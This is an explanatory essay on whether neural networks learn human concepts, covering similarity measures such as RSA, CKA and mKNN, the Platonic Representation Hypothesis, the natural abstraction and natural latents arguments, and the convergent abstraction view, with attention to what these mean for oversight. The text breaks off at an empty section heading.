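# Do neural networks learn human concepts, and does overseeing them depend on it?

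## Representations, concepts and how their similarity is measured

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers set by training rather than on rules written by a programmer. It converts an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers to produce an output. Anyone with access to the network can read the numbers each layer produces, but it is much harder to say what they represent. Many researchers have studied whether they represent anything a person would recognise, such as dogs or the colour red. The question matters for oversight, which means checking what an AI system is doing and correcting it when it goes wrong, because people who look inside a system usually start from concepts they already have.

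Researchers have also noticed that networks built separately often develop similar internal patterns, and some now ask whether human minds have similar patterns too. Much of the evidence consists of similarity scores, whose meaning depends on what the researcher compared and which formula they used.

### What a network holds inside

A representation is the pattern of internal numbers, or activations, that a network produces for an input. If a layer has *d* neurons, each input becomes a point in a space of *d* dimensions. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the representations of *n* inputs as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Comparing two networks then means comparing two matrices in which corresponding rows come from the same input, such as a photograph, or from paired inputs, such as a photograph and its caption.

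*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) contrasts this engineering sense of "representation" with the one used in the philosophy of mind, where a state has to be *about* something. It borrows a puzzle from Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and also when a horse is in view in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes misfire, or it might represent dogs-or-badly-lit-horses. Correlation alone cannot settle which, and similarity scores are a kind of correlation. The engineering sense is enough for measuring whether two networks organise inputs alike, but not for concluding that their internal states are about the same part of reality.

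A concept is a way in which a mind or a model groups or describes things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines it as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that stays recognisable across contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept in this sense, but the word "bank" is not, because it can also mean the side of a river. The definition allows for concepts that have no natural human description. A human concept is one that people have or can readily learn.

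A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to single neurons, to directions in activation space and to components of larger circuits. Barez and colleagues also require that a feature's activity predict the presence of a concept, and that turning the activity up or down change the behaviour associated with that concept. At one point they reserve the word for representations of human-interpretable concepts, which is too narrow here because it would make a network's features human ones by definition.

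The simplest place a concept could be in a network is a single neuron. If a neuron is active at the word "blue" and quiet elsewhere, and increasing its activation pushes the output towards blue things, it is fair to call it a neuron for blue. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues describe a common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons.

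Researchers therefore turned to directions. A direction is a fixed vector φ in activation space, and the projection φᵀh of an activation h onto it gives the strength of the feature. Researchers have found a direction for refusal in language models and can make a model more or less likely to refuse by adding or subtracting it. According to the survey, the direction may still be only one of several internal structures that carry refusal.

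Concepts can also be represented by clusters. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) clusters the image patches that most excite a neuron and looks for words to fit each cluster, so one neuron may have several descriptions. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) instead groups neurons that fire together and treats each group as the unit. Some concepts may need a curved surface, or manifold. The hours of the day, for instance, might lie on a ring. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into simple features, tend to break such a surface into many small overlapping pieces, none of which shows the shape of the whole.

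The last form consists of similarities between inputs and has no location. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) describe a representation *f* by its kernel, the table of similarities K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩ between every pair of inputs, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. On this view, a network's concept of a dog is the pattern in which its representations of dogs are close to one another, fairly close to those of wolves, and far from those of trucks.

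Rotating a network's activation space preserves every distance between activations but changes the mixture of things each neuron responds to. A similarity score based on distances therefore cannot show whether any single neuron is meaningful to a person. Finding a neuron with a clear label also gives little information about how the rest of the space is arranged.

A feature is human-legible if someone can describe it, in words or through examples, well enough for a person to predict what it does. Prediction is the demanding part, because a label may fit the examples that suggested it but fail on new ones. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a property that only some concepts have, and they observe that most research has gone to concepts people readily understand. Concepts that matter to a network's computation but fit no human category have been studied much less, so the published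 features are a skewed sample.

### Words, judgements and brains

Like "feature", the term "human concept" has no single meaning. Experimenters use it for at least three kinds of data. All three appear in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023), which was assembled from photographs of everyday objects.

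In the simplest sense, a human concept is a word or category. The collection draws on 1,854 object concepts that have names in American English and can be photographed. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, which takes its pictures from the same source, gives *dog*, *car*, *spaghetti* and *foot* as examples. Testing a network against categories shows whether it can tell them apart, but not how it relates them to each other. A network might name all 1,854 correctly and still place dogs nearer to spaghetti than to wolves.

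People's similarity judgements can fill that gap. Hebart and colleagues showed people three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Covering every possible triplet would have taken 1.06 billion answers, and they collected 4.70 million from 12,340 participants. They then fitted a model that places each object on 66 dimensions, such as plant-related or dessert. The model predicted about 64% of choices it had not seen, compared with 33% for guessing. Because people disagree with each other, the highest achievable score was about 68%. When the same person saw the same triplet twice, their answers agreed about 86% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because only 16 to 20 other triplets came in between, but the difference between 68% and 86% suggests that individuals have their own consistent ways of judging similarity. The "human" pattern that researchers compare a network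 with is an average over people who differ.

The remaining sense is a brain response. Three volunteers viewed 8,740 images of 720 objects in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Four others viewed 22,448 images during magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields with much finer timing. These datasets cover more images than the odd-one-out data but far fewer people.

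The three senses are related, and some researchers study the relation directly. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, for example, uses the dimensions from the odd-one-out task to predict the fMRI responses. Such a prediction has to be tested, so a match in one sense cannot substitute for a match in another. Brains also carry information about an image that people don't use when deciding which object is the odd one out.

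### Four measures

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and suits comparisons between very different systems, because it never matches neurons to neurons. For each system, compute the dissimilarity δ between every pair of items, then ask whether the two systems rank the pairs in the same order:

$$D^X_{ij}=\delta(x_i,x_j),\qquad \mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_S\big(\mathrm{vec}(D^X),\,\mathrm{vec}(D^Y)\big)$$

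Here vec lists each pair once and ρ_S is Spearman's rank correlation. Researchers can choose δ freely, and their choice affects the result. In this form, RSA uses only the ordering of the pairs and ignores the coordinates of the points and the size of the gaps between them.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) keeps the sizes. Let X_c and Y_c be the two matrices after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, write it, is

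$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X_c^{\top}Y_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^{\top}X_c\rVert_F\,\lVert Y_c^{\top}Y_c\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when pairs with a large inner product in one space also have a large one in the other. It ignores rotation and uniform rescaling. It also gives little weight to directions along which the items vary only slightly. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), the paper that brought CKA to neural networks, shows that it weights agreement by the amount of variance each direction explains. The weighting can mislead. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), artificial data tuned to score well against a target dataset picked up its single largest direction of variation first, and high CKA was no guarantee that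 the data encoded the information needed for the task as the neural recordings did.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) gives up on the large-scale picture. For each item *i*, find its *k* nearest neighbours in each space, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and average the share they have in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

mKNN ignores how far away the neighbours are, their order within the set, and everything beyond the *k*th. Huh and colleagues preferred it to CKA partly because the similarity between very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be worth measuring. They had also tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. A related score divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two sets instead of by *k*. Two lists of ten that share five items score 0.5 on mKNN and 0.33 on the related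 score.

Unrelated representations score above zero on average on these scales. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected mKNN score for independent representations is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours among n = 1,024 items. For raw CKA, the baseline grows with the width of the layer, so some researchers estimate it by shuffling the pairing of items and then subtract it (null calibration).

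Neural predictivity applies when one of the two systems is a brain. The experimenter fits a linear map from the network's activations to each recorded unit *i*, usually a voxel or an electrode, and tests it on images held back from the fitting. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) fits a separate regression to each voxel and reports the share of variance explained:

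$$R_i^2=1-\frac{\sum_t (v_{i,t}-\hat v_{i,t})^2}{\sum_t (v_{i,t}-\bar v_i)^2}$$

with v the recorded response to image *t*, v̂ the prediction and v̄ the mean. Many laboratories report a correlation instead, and a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to only a quarter of the variance.

Recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would score below 1. Researchers usually correct for this by dividing the score by a noise ceiling, the highest score possible given the noise. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) define the brain score as the average over units of S_i/NC_i, where S_i is the raw score and NC_i the ceiling. If signal and noise have equal variance in a single viewing, the highest reachable correlation is √(1/2), or 0.71; averaging twelve viewings raises it to √(12/13), or 0.96. The ceiling must itself be estimated, and Maier and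 colleagues find that the common methods underestimate it in various settings, which inflates the brain score and makes a network look more brain-like than it is.

Predictivity does not fall when a network contains things the brain does not, because the regression can use a few of a thousand dimensions and discard the others. It can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so distances inside the network need not resemble those in the brain. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that a high linear CKA implies a high regression score, but a high regression score is compatible with low CKA and with a wide range of RSA values.

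### Five items on a line

The measures can give different results for the same two models. Suppose each model has a layer with one neuron, which represents each item as a single number. Model A places dog, wolf, cat, car and truck at 0, 1, 3, 10 and 12. Model B places them at 0, 1, 3, 30 and 50.

In both models, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf, the wolf's is the dog and the cat's is the wolf, while the car and truck are nearest to each other. All five nearest neighbours match, so mKNN at *k* = 1 is 1.0, against a chance level of 0.25. mKNN is also 1.0 for larger values of *k*.

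CKA first subtracts the means, 5.2 for A and 16.8 for B. The products of the centred values sum to 473.2, and the squares of the centred values sum to 118.8 in A and 1,998.8 in B. With a single neuron, the formula reduces to a squared correlation, 473.2² / (118.8 × 1,998.8), which is about 0.94. A straight line fitted from A to B would therefore explain about 94% of the variance in B.

Yet car and truck are 2 apart in A and 20 apart in B. The fitted line misses this too, since it would put them about 8 apart. If someone monitoring the models treated items within 5 units of each other as the same kind of thing, they would get animals and vehicles in A, but animals, cars and trucks in B. Two models can have the same neighbours for every item but different distances between them, so a rule based on one model's distances may fail on the other.

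The opposite can also happen, for example if model C is the same as model A except that the wolf is at 2.5, closer to the cat than to the dog.

| Pair | mKNN (k = 1) | Linear CKA | RSA (absolute distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| A and C | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

C is more similar to A by CKA, but B is more similar by mKNN. Neither score is wrong. Moving the wolf barely affects CKA because the distance between animals and vehicles accounts for most of the variance, and spreading out the vehicles doesn't affect mKNN because no neighbours changed. With real networks, nobody can check the answer by eye, and there is no agreed standard of correctness. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, had to use six different definitions of the right answer.

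### Three claims

Much of the dispute over whether networks share our concepts comes from running together claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that models resemble each other internally, which can be tested with two networks and a set of inputs, without human data. Convergence is the stronger claim that this resemblance grows as models become larger or more capable, and a single high similarity score does not establish it. Klabunde and colleagues point out that seemingly similar representations can produce different outputs, and that similar outputs can come from different representations.

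Another claim is that models resemble people. Testing it requires data from people, because two networks could agree closely on a distinction that no person draws. The result also depends on whether the experimenter compares the models with people's words, judgements or brain responses.

For oversight, the most important claim is that an overseer can use the resemblance between a network's representations and human concepts. This requires features that people can interpret, and a feature can match human data without being interpretable. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how language models anchor the meaning of abstract words, searched for individual features whose activity follows the dimensions on which people ground meaning, such as sensation, inner states and social life. Some correlations were substantial, at 0.58 for the sensory dimension and 0.65 for inner states. But most of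 the highly correlated features had no obvious meaning, and an automatic description of the sensory one mentioned only edible foods and taste, a small part of what the senses cover. An overseer who took that feature to represent "sensory content" would expect it to respond to a loud noise, but would have little evidence that it does.

A feature does not strictly need to resemble an existing human concept to be useful, either. People learn new concepts, so a feature that matches none of today's concepts could become understandable once somebody finds examples that teach it.

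## The view that capable learners arrive at the same concepts

Different learners might come to describe the same world in the same way, because few descriptions fit it well. Versions of this idea differ in what the learners are supposed to share, which may be individual features, the distances between inputs, or the information a concept carries.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed an early version of this view for neural networks in *Zoom In*, writing that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In four image networks with different designs, they had found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond where fine detail meets a smooth area. Some of these features also appeared in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. If the pattern held generally,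 researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new model. Otherwise, they would have to study a few important models one at a time and hope that these stopped changing every year.

Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal. Curves are also much simpler than concepts such as *dog*, and the essay left open whether such low-level features were the exception or the rule. It warned that correlations can mislead, because a neuron that detects fur and one that detects whole dogs will be active on many of the same photographs. Better evidence would be matching features in several layers of different networks, connected by the same pattern of weights.

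### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues made a broader claim, about whole representations instead of single features. They started from an earlier suggestion, the "Anna Karenina scenario", that all networks which perform well represent the world in the same way. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis adds that this shared representation is a statistical model of the reality behind the data. Events in the world produce both pictures and sentences, so a network that models either one well enough should end up modelling the events. Huh and colleagues compare this with convergent realism, the view in philosophy of science that successive theories get closer to the truth.

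They give three reasons to expect convergence, and each concerns a different part of training.

The first reason to expect convergence is that each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer representations suit a hundred tasks than suit one. A network that only separates dogs from trucks could rely on the presence of wheels, but that would not be enough if it also had to name breeds, judge distances and describe scenes. Large datasets have a similar effect, because each example adds a constraint. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text in practice involves many tasks at once, which would explain why language models are strongly constrained in this way.

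The next reason to expect networks to learn similar representations is that larger networks can express more functions. If one representation is best for a given training objective, two small networks may both be unable to express it and may learn different approximations. Two larger networks are more likely to come close to it, and therefore to each other. The argument extends to networks with different objectives only if those objectives have similar best solutions.

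Greater capacity also creates a problem, since a large network has room for needlessly complicated solutions that no other network would share. But Huh and colleagues point out that deep networks tend to find simple fits to their data even when the training objective doesn't reward simplicity, and they suggest that this tendency strengthens with size.

The argument from tasks is the most intuitive of the three, but it needs the other two because tasks constrain a network's outputs, and many internal representations can produce the same outputs. For example, in a network whose layers only multiply by matrices, one layer could stretch some direction tenfold and the next could shrink it back. The outputs would stay the same, but the distances between the inputs' representations after the first of these layers would change. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) use this freedom in *Proof of a perfect platonic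 representation hypothesis* to show that almost all of the best solutions for such a network are not aligned with those of another network.

They then prove that ordinary training reaches the aligned solutions anyway. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps, each calculated from a few randomly chosen examples. To a first approximation, the size and randomness of these steps penalize large gradients. Among all the equally accurate solutions, this penalty selects those in which every layer of one network matches every layer of the other, up to rotation and rescaling. The two networks can differ in depth and width and can receive differently transformed versions of the same inputs, but they must learn the same target.

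This result supports the hypothesis, but the explanation differs from the one Huh and colleagues gave. Ziyin and Chuang write that "none of the previously conjectured mechanisms" causes the alignment in their model. Huh and colleagues had listed weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights, among the possible sources of simplicity. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the alignment theorem first appeared, shows that weight decay makes the representation less universal in the same kind of model. The proof establishes that training can produce perfect convergence, but these networks can only compute linear functions, so it remains open how far training does this in the networks people use.

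### Learning what occurs with what

Huh and colleagues also propose one candidate for the common representation, which they derive for an idealised world of separate events in sequence, z₁, z₂ and so on. A camera turns each event into an image, and a writer turns it into a sentence. Each event has exactly one image and one sentence, and either is enough to identify the event.

Now train a network on the images by contrastive learning. The network receives pairs of images and has to tell whether they come from nearby moments or were drawn at random. It answers by placing each image at a point in space and using the inner product of two points as its estimate of the log-odds that the pair is a real one. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best solution satisfies

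$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P_{\mathrm{coor}}(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where P_coor is the probability that the two images occur near each other and c is a constant. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If dogs make up 1% of observations and leashes 0.5%, chance alone would make 0.005% of nearby pairs a dog followed by a leash. If the true figure is 0.2%, the pair is 40 times as common as chance predicts, and its PMI is log 40, or about 3.7.

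Each event has exactly one image, so two images occur together exactly as often as the events they depict. The same is true of sentences. A contrastive network trained only on sentences therefore learns the same PMI values as one trained only on images, apart from the constant. The constant cancels when inner products are converted into distances, so both networks place any two events the same distance apart.

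The result assumes that events are discrete, that observations are reversible, and that inner products can reproduce the PMI table. Huh and colleagues call the last condition mild, but their example of when it holds is quite restrictive. It requires that each event recur near itself often enough and that no two different events occur together more often than chance, but dogs and leashes do. These requirements are sufficient but not necessary, so the result may hold more widely than this proof shows.

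Real data most obviously break the reversibility condition. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey the experience of a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They therefore expect two models to align only as far as the information shared by their inputs and the capacity of each model allow. They concede other limits too. Robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world and shows less convergence so far. A system built for one narrow purpose, such as predicting protein structures, may do best with shortcuts that other systems would not share. Researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, which could make representations human-like for reasons unrelated to reality. In Huh and colleagues' own comparison of vision and language models, the neighbour overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible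 1.

The choice of training objective also matters. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which two learners have different contrastive objectives. With large samples, the learners rank pairs of items by distance in the same order but disagree on the distances, because each converts the same co-occurrence relation into distance by a different increasing function. They would have the same nearest neighbours but could have different gaps between groups, like models A and B in the earlier example of five items on a line. Experiments confirmed the main predictions in the simplified model, but several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions.

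Shi and colleagues also point out that the hypothesis, taken literally, means that models agree on all distances, while its main evidence comes from neighbour overlap, a much weaker standard. They write that it "remains open" whether real models are converging by the stronger standard. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what models would converge to.

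Colour allows a limited test of the idealised argument against real data and human perception. Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours appear within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and arranged the colours in three dimensions so that those with high PMI were close together. They did the same for 20 colour words, using the distances between sentence embeddings in two language models. After rotating and rescaling the results to fit, they compared them with CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look equally different to people. All the layouts were roughly the same. Colour is a favourable case, since it has few dimensions and people's judgements of it are unusually well measured. Still, language models could apparently recover much of the relation between colours such as red and orange from text alone.

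### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth reached a similar view from a different starting point. He wanted to know how anyone could specify a goal for an AI system when people care about things like trees and other people, but physics describes only particles and fields. His answer, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that any capable learner would find the concept *tree*. His 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* sets out a plan for checking the hypothesis, which it divides into three claims called abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

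Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict how it will move the rest of a gearbox. Wentworth attributes this to chaos. If balls bounce around a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until nobody can predict where any ball is. Only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain predictable, because they stay the same. Science also depends on a small number of variables being enough. Billions of things could conceivably affect the speed of a sled, including the phase of the moon, but controlling about a dozen of them gives a consistent result.

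Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. One argument for it comes from how children learn words. A child can learn a new word from a handful of examples, far too few to rule out everything else the word could mean. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that the child must therefore have done nearly all the work of finding candidate meanings before hearing the word. Children and adults find the same candidates, which suggests that people share a way of dividing up the world. This agreement is weaker evidence about other kinds of mind, because people also share a brain design and a culture.

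Convergence extends the claim to those other minds. A wide variety of learners, on this view, will find and use approximately the same summaries, though they need not all have the same concepts at any one time. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a detailed reconstruction and critique of Wentworth's work, gives the example of someone who has never seen snow and has no concept of it, but would acquire one after very few encounters. If convergence holds, most of an AI's unfamiliar concepts will be ones people could learn, except perhaps where a much larger system keeps track of more detail than a human brain can hold.

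Chan, Lang and Jenner also make explicit the assumption that useful concepts form a roughly discrete set, which is needed for learners to have recognisably the same concepts. Suppose one learner tracks a gear's speed and its temperature, and another tracks some weighted sum of the two. Both discard the motions of individual atoms and keep information that matters at a distance, but their concepts differ. To rule out such differences, the set must include speed and temperature but not their weighted sums.

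Wentworth wanted to test abstractability and human-compatibility by experiment, and hoped to prove much of the convergence claim. He planned to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate which information survives at a distance, and see whether people recognised the resulting summaries. He would then train various learners on the simulated systems and look for the same summaries inside them. His eventual goal was a measuring instrument that could list the concepts in any environment.

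### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell later proved a theorem about when one agent's concept must be expressible in another's terms. It addresses an old problem associated with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two theories can make identical predictions but have entirely different contents. If so, we would learn nothing about an AI's concepts from knowing that it predicts the world as well as we do.

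In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might see there. Alice explains the observations with a latent variable, Λ, which she infers rather than observes directly, and Bob explains them with his own latent variable, Λ′. The theorem gives the conditions Λ must meet for Alice to be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses.

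Take a box of gas in equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are the exact states of the molecules in two well-separated regions, and Alice's variable is the temperature. It has two relevant properties. The first is *mediation*, which means that once the temperature is known, the molecules in one region give no further information about those in the other:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

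The other is *redundancy*. Alice can work out the temperature from either region alone, so neither leaves any uncertainty about it:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_1)=H(\Lambda\mid X_2)=0$$

H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, measured in bits. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. In a real gas, the properties hold only approximately.

Bob may use any variable that also mediates between the two regions, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. The temperature is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, so, given Bob's value, it must be independent of itself. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it has a single possible value. Bob's variable therefore determines the temperature, and anyone who knows its value could in principle calculate what Alice means by "temperature".

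The theorem also includes the converse, that *only* a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob's variable might be X₁ itself, the complete state of the molecules in the first region. It mediates trivially, since it leaves nothing about X₁ unknown. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in this case, she must be able to calculate it from X₁ alone. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so she must also be able to calculate it from X₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

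The theorem guarantees that Alice's concept can be recovered from Bob's, but not the reverse. Bob's list of molecules determines the temperature, for example, but many different lists are consistent with the same temperature. If Alice is a person and Bob a machine, the machine could therefore know a great deal that the person has no way of expressing. The translation works both ways only if Bob's variable is also a natural latent.

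Wentworth and Lorell show that small departures from the conditions lead to small errors, and they calculate one case. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The coin's bias is unknown, and all biases are equally likely beforehand. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once it is known. The majority side is nearly redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. The two majorities can differ when the coin is close to fair, and on average the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, the bias leaves at most twice that much uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits. The uncertainty before any flips is one bit, so the bias nearly determines the majority.

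Neither quantity in this example is a perfect natural latent. The majority side does not mediate, because the two batches will also tend to agree on whether heads won by a little or a lot, and that can't be known from the majority side alone. The bias does mediate, but it can be estimated from 1,000 flips only to within about 0.03. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from either batch, but the rounded value no longer mediates. If we round to the nearest tenth, coins of bias 0.56 and 0.64 both count as 0.6, yet the first would produce about 560 heads in each batch and the second about 640. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that in similar cases, such as repeated rolls of a loaded die, the bias is close enough to count as a natural latent. They also state that some situations have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

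### From translation to shared concepts

The theorem is mathematically sound for two ideal agents. Applying it to a person and a neural network requires accepting its assumptions, and several objections that Chan, Lang and Jenner raised against Wentworth's earlier work bear on those assumptions.

One assumption is that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles that are always on the same side of a line. If X₁ and X₂ are the particles' positions, you can tell from either one which side both are on, so that fact is redundant. But a physicist could instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and those two variables share no information. Wentworth replies that physical influences are local, which makes some divisions much more natural than others. That seems right for patches of a gas, but it is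 less obvious for subjects such as law or friendship, where nobody has specified what the parts are.

The objection about encoding is harder to answer. "Bob's variable determines Alice's" means that a function from one to the other exists, not that anyone can compute it. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. If Bob scrambled a concept with such a function, no information would be missing and the theorem would be satisfied, but Alice couldn't read the concept. Chan, Lang and Jenner made this point two years before the theorem appeared, and it still applies because the theorem measures translatability by entropy. People who say that a network shares our concepts usually mean that the translation is easy.

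Some of the earlier criticism no longer applies. Wentworth's first results described what happens at infinite distance, where, as Chan, Lang and Jenner observed, even information about a gear's rotation is lost. The 2025 theorem gives explicit error bounds for finite cases, but it still doesn't show that natural latents are few or that they form a discrete set.

The largest gap is between translation and convergence. The theorem shows that *if* Alice's concept is a natural latent, an agent like Bob has the information to reconstruct it, but not that Bob, or any real learner, will represent it separately. Wentworth and Lorell say that convergence was not their main focus, but they offer two plausible reasons, short of proof, to expect training to produce natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that carries all the information one part of the world gives about another, so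 a system that can pass along only limited information should tend to compute it. It is also the largest variable recoverable from every part, so it should be useful to a system that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs.

So the question has to be settled by experiment, and in 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised Wentworth's programme for having run no major experiments. They found mixed evidence in other research. Image networks often develop similar features, but in one study of small networks trained to combine mathematical symmetries, different networks learned different representations, even with the same design and the same order of training examples. The theoretical programme has also stayed small, with between one and ten full-time researchers according to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research.

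Even if capable learners arrive at the same concepts as we do, they may not learn our values. Wentworth distinguishes human values from the things humans care about. He is fairly confident about the things humans care about. He once put the probability that the hypothesis holds and that these things are natural abstractions at about 70%, and later raised it to at least 85%. He is less sure about values, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. A machine could have exactly our concept of a person, and identify people as reliably as we do, without representing what we think people are owed.

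## The view that agreement depends on shared data and shared pressures

Learners might agree on concepts because few concepts fit the world well, or because people train them in similar ways. Biology has a similar puzzle. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs separately evolved much the same shape from very different-looking ancestors, because few shapes let an animal swim fast without wasting energy. Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and evolved different bodies. The shared shape also depended on a backbone, which sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs all inherited from a common ancestor.

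### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

Jan Kulveit, who studies complex systems at Charles University in Prague, applies this comparison to concepts in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026). He expects two learners to form the same concept when they have similar data, face similar pressures, try to do similar things and have few good solutions available. If any of these conditions changes, they may form different concepts.

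Some pressures apply to every learner. Computation uses energy, so compressing information is useful. An exact description of an apple's atoms would need about 10²⁵ numbers, but the apple's position, momentum and a few other facts are enough for most purposes. Kulveit therefore expects almost anything that models the world, including animal brains and video codecs, to represent solid bodies.

Kulveit expects other concepts to be less widespread. Aliens who shared only our physics would probably discover arithmetic and geometry. If they also lived at our scale of metres, seconds and kilograms, they would probably have categories like liquids, containers and tools. He adds the concepts of apples, money and promises for aliens who studied Earth or learned from human data. Language models learn from human data, so finding the concept of a promise in one is weak evidence about minds in general.

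Agreement can also fail when someone optimises an input to score as highly as possible on some concept in a network. A classifier that recognises ordinary photographs of apples may label such a photograph a toaster after a change people barely notice. Training on several resolutions at once makes such classifiers much more human-like. Kulveit takes this to suggest that our visual concepts depend partly on architecture.

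Kulveit is most concerned about moral concepts. In *Dialogue*, an exchange about whether goodness is a natural abstraction, the researcher known as Davidad argues that recent language models "have grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good". Kulveit allows that a model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 may be genuinely good, but he doesn't know whether its concept of goodness matches ours outside familiar cases. If it doesn't, a system optimised hard against that concept could end up in the cases where the two differ.

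### Why agreement between similar learners proves little

Kulveit accepts that networks often agree, and that the theorem about natural latents identifies one real source of agreement, namely situations where the world supplies a stable summary. But he points out that most of the evidence for natural abstractions would look the same if agreement came from shared pressures.

Bayes' rule makes the difficulty precise. Let W be the hypothesis that the world dictates the concepts, S the hypothesis that shared conditions produce the agreement, and E an experimental result. Then

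$$\frac{P(W\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid W)}{P(E\mid S)}\cdot\frac{P(W)}{P(S)}$$

Suppose two networks trained on similar photographs have a 95% chance of agreeing if W is true and a 90% chance if S is true. Seeing them agree multiplies the odds in favour of W by only 1.06. If the networks had learned from very different data, the chance of agreement might be 80% under W and only 20% under S, and agreement would multiply the odds by four. These numbers are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them. Testing a hundred more networks trained on similar photographs would add little, because they would all share the conditions that might explain the result.

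Two networks are not independent just because their architectures differ. Willison (2024) quotes James Betker of OpenAI, who had trained many generative models there and concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". Betker's remark is informal, and it concerns what models do rather than how they represent things. Still, if he is even roughly right, agreement between two architectures trained on the same data is weak evidence about the world beyond that data.

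One commenter on Kulveit's post replied that the pressures that matter are nearly universal, since every learner has to predict well and use time and memory efficiently. If those pressures are enough, there is little difference between the two hypotheses. Similarly, wings evolved repeatedly, and it makes little difference whether we attribute this to the laws of flight or to the pressure those laws put on animals. But if learners must also share a language, a sensory system or a type of architecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis becomes much weaker. The disagreement is mostly about how much two learners must have in common before they agree.

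### Data that people have already filtered

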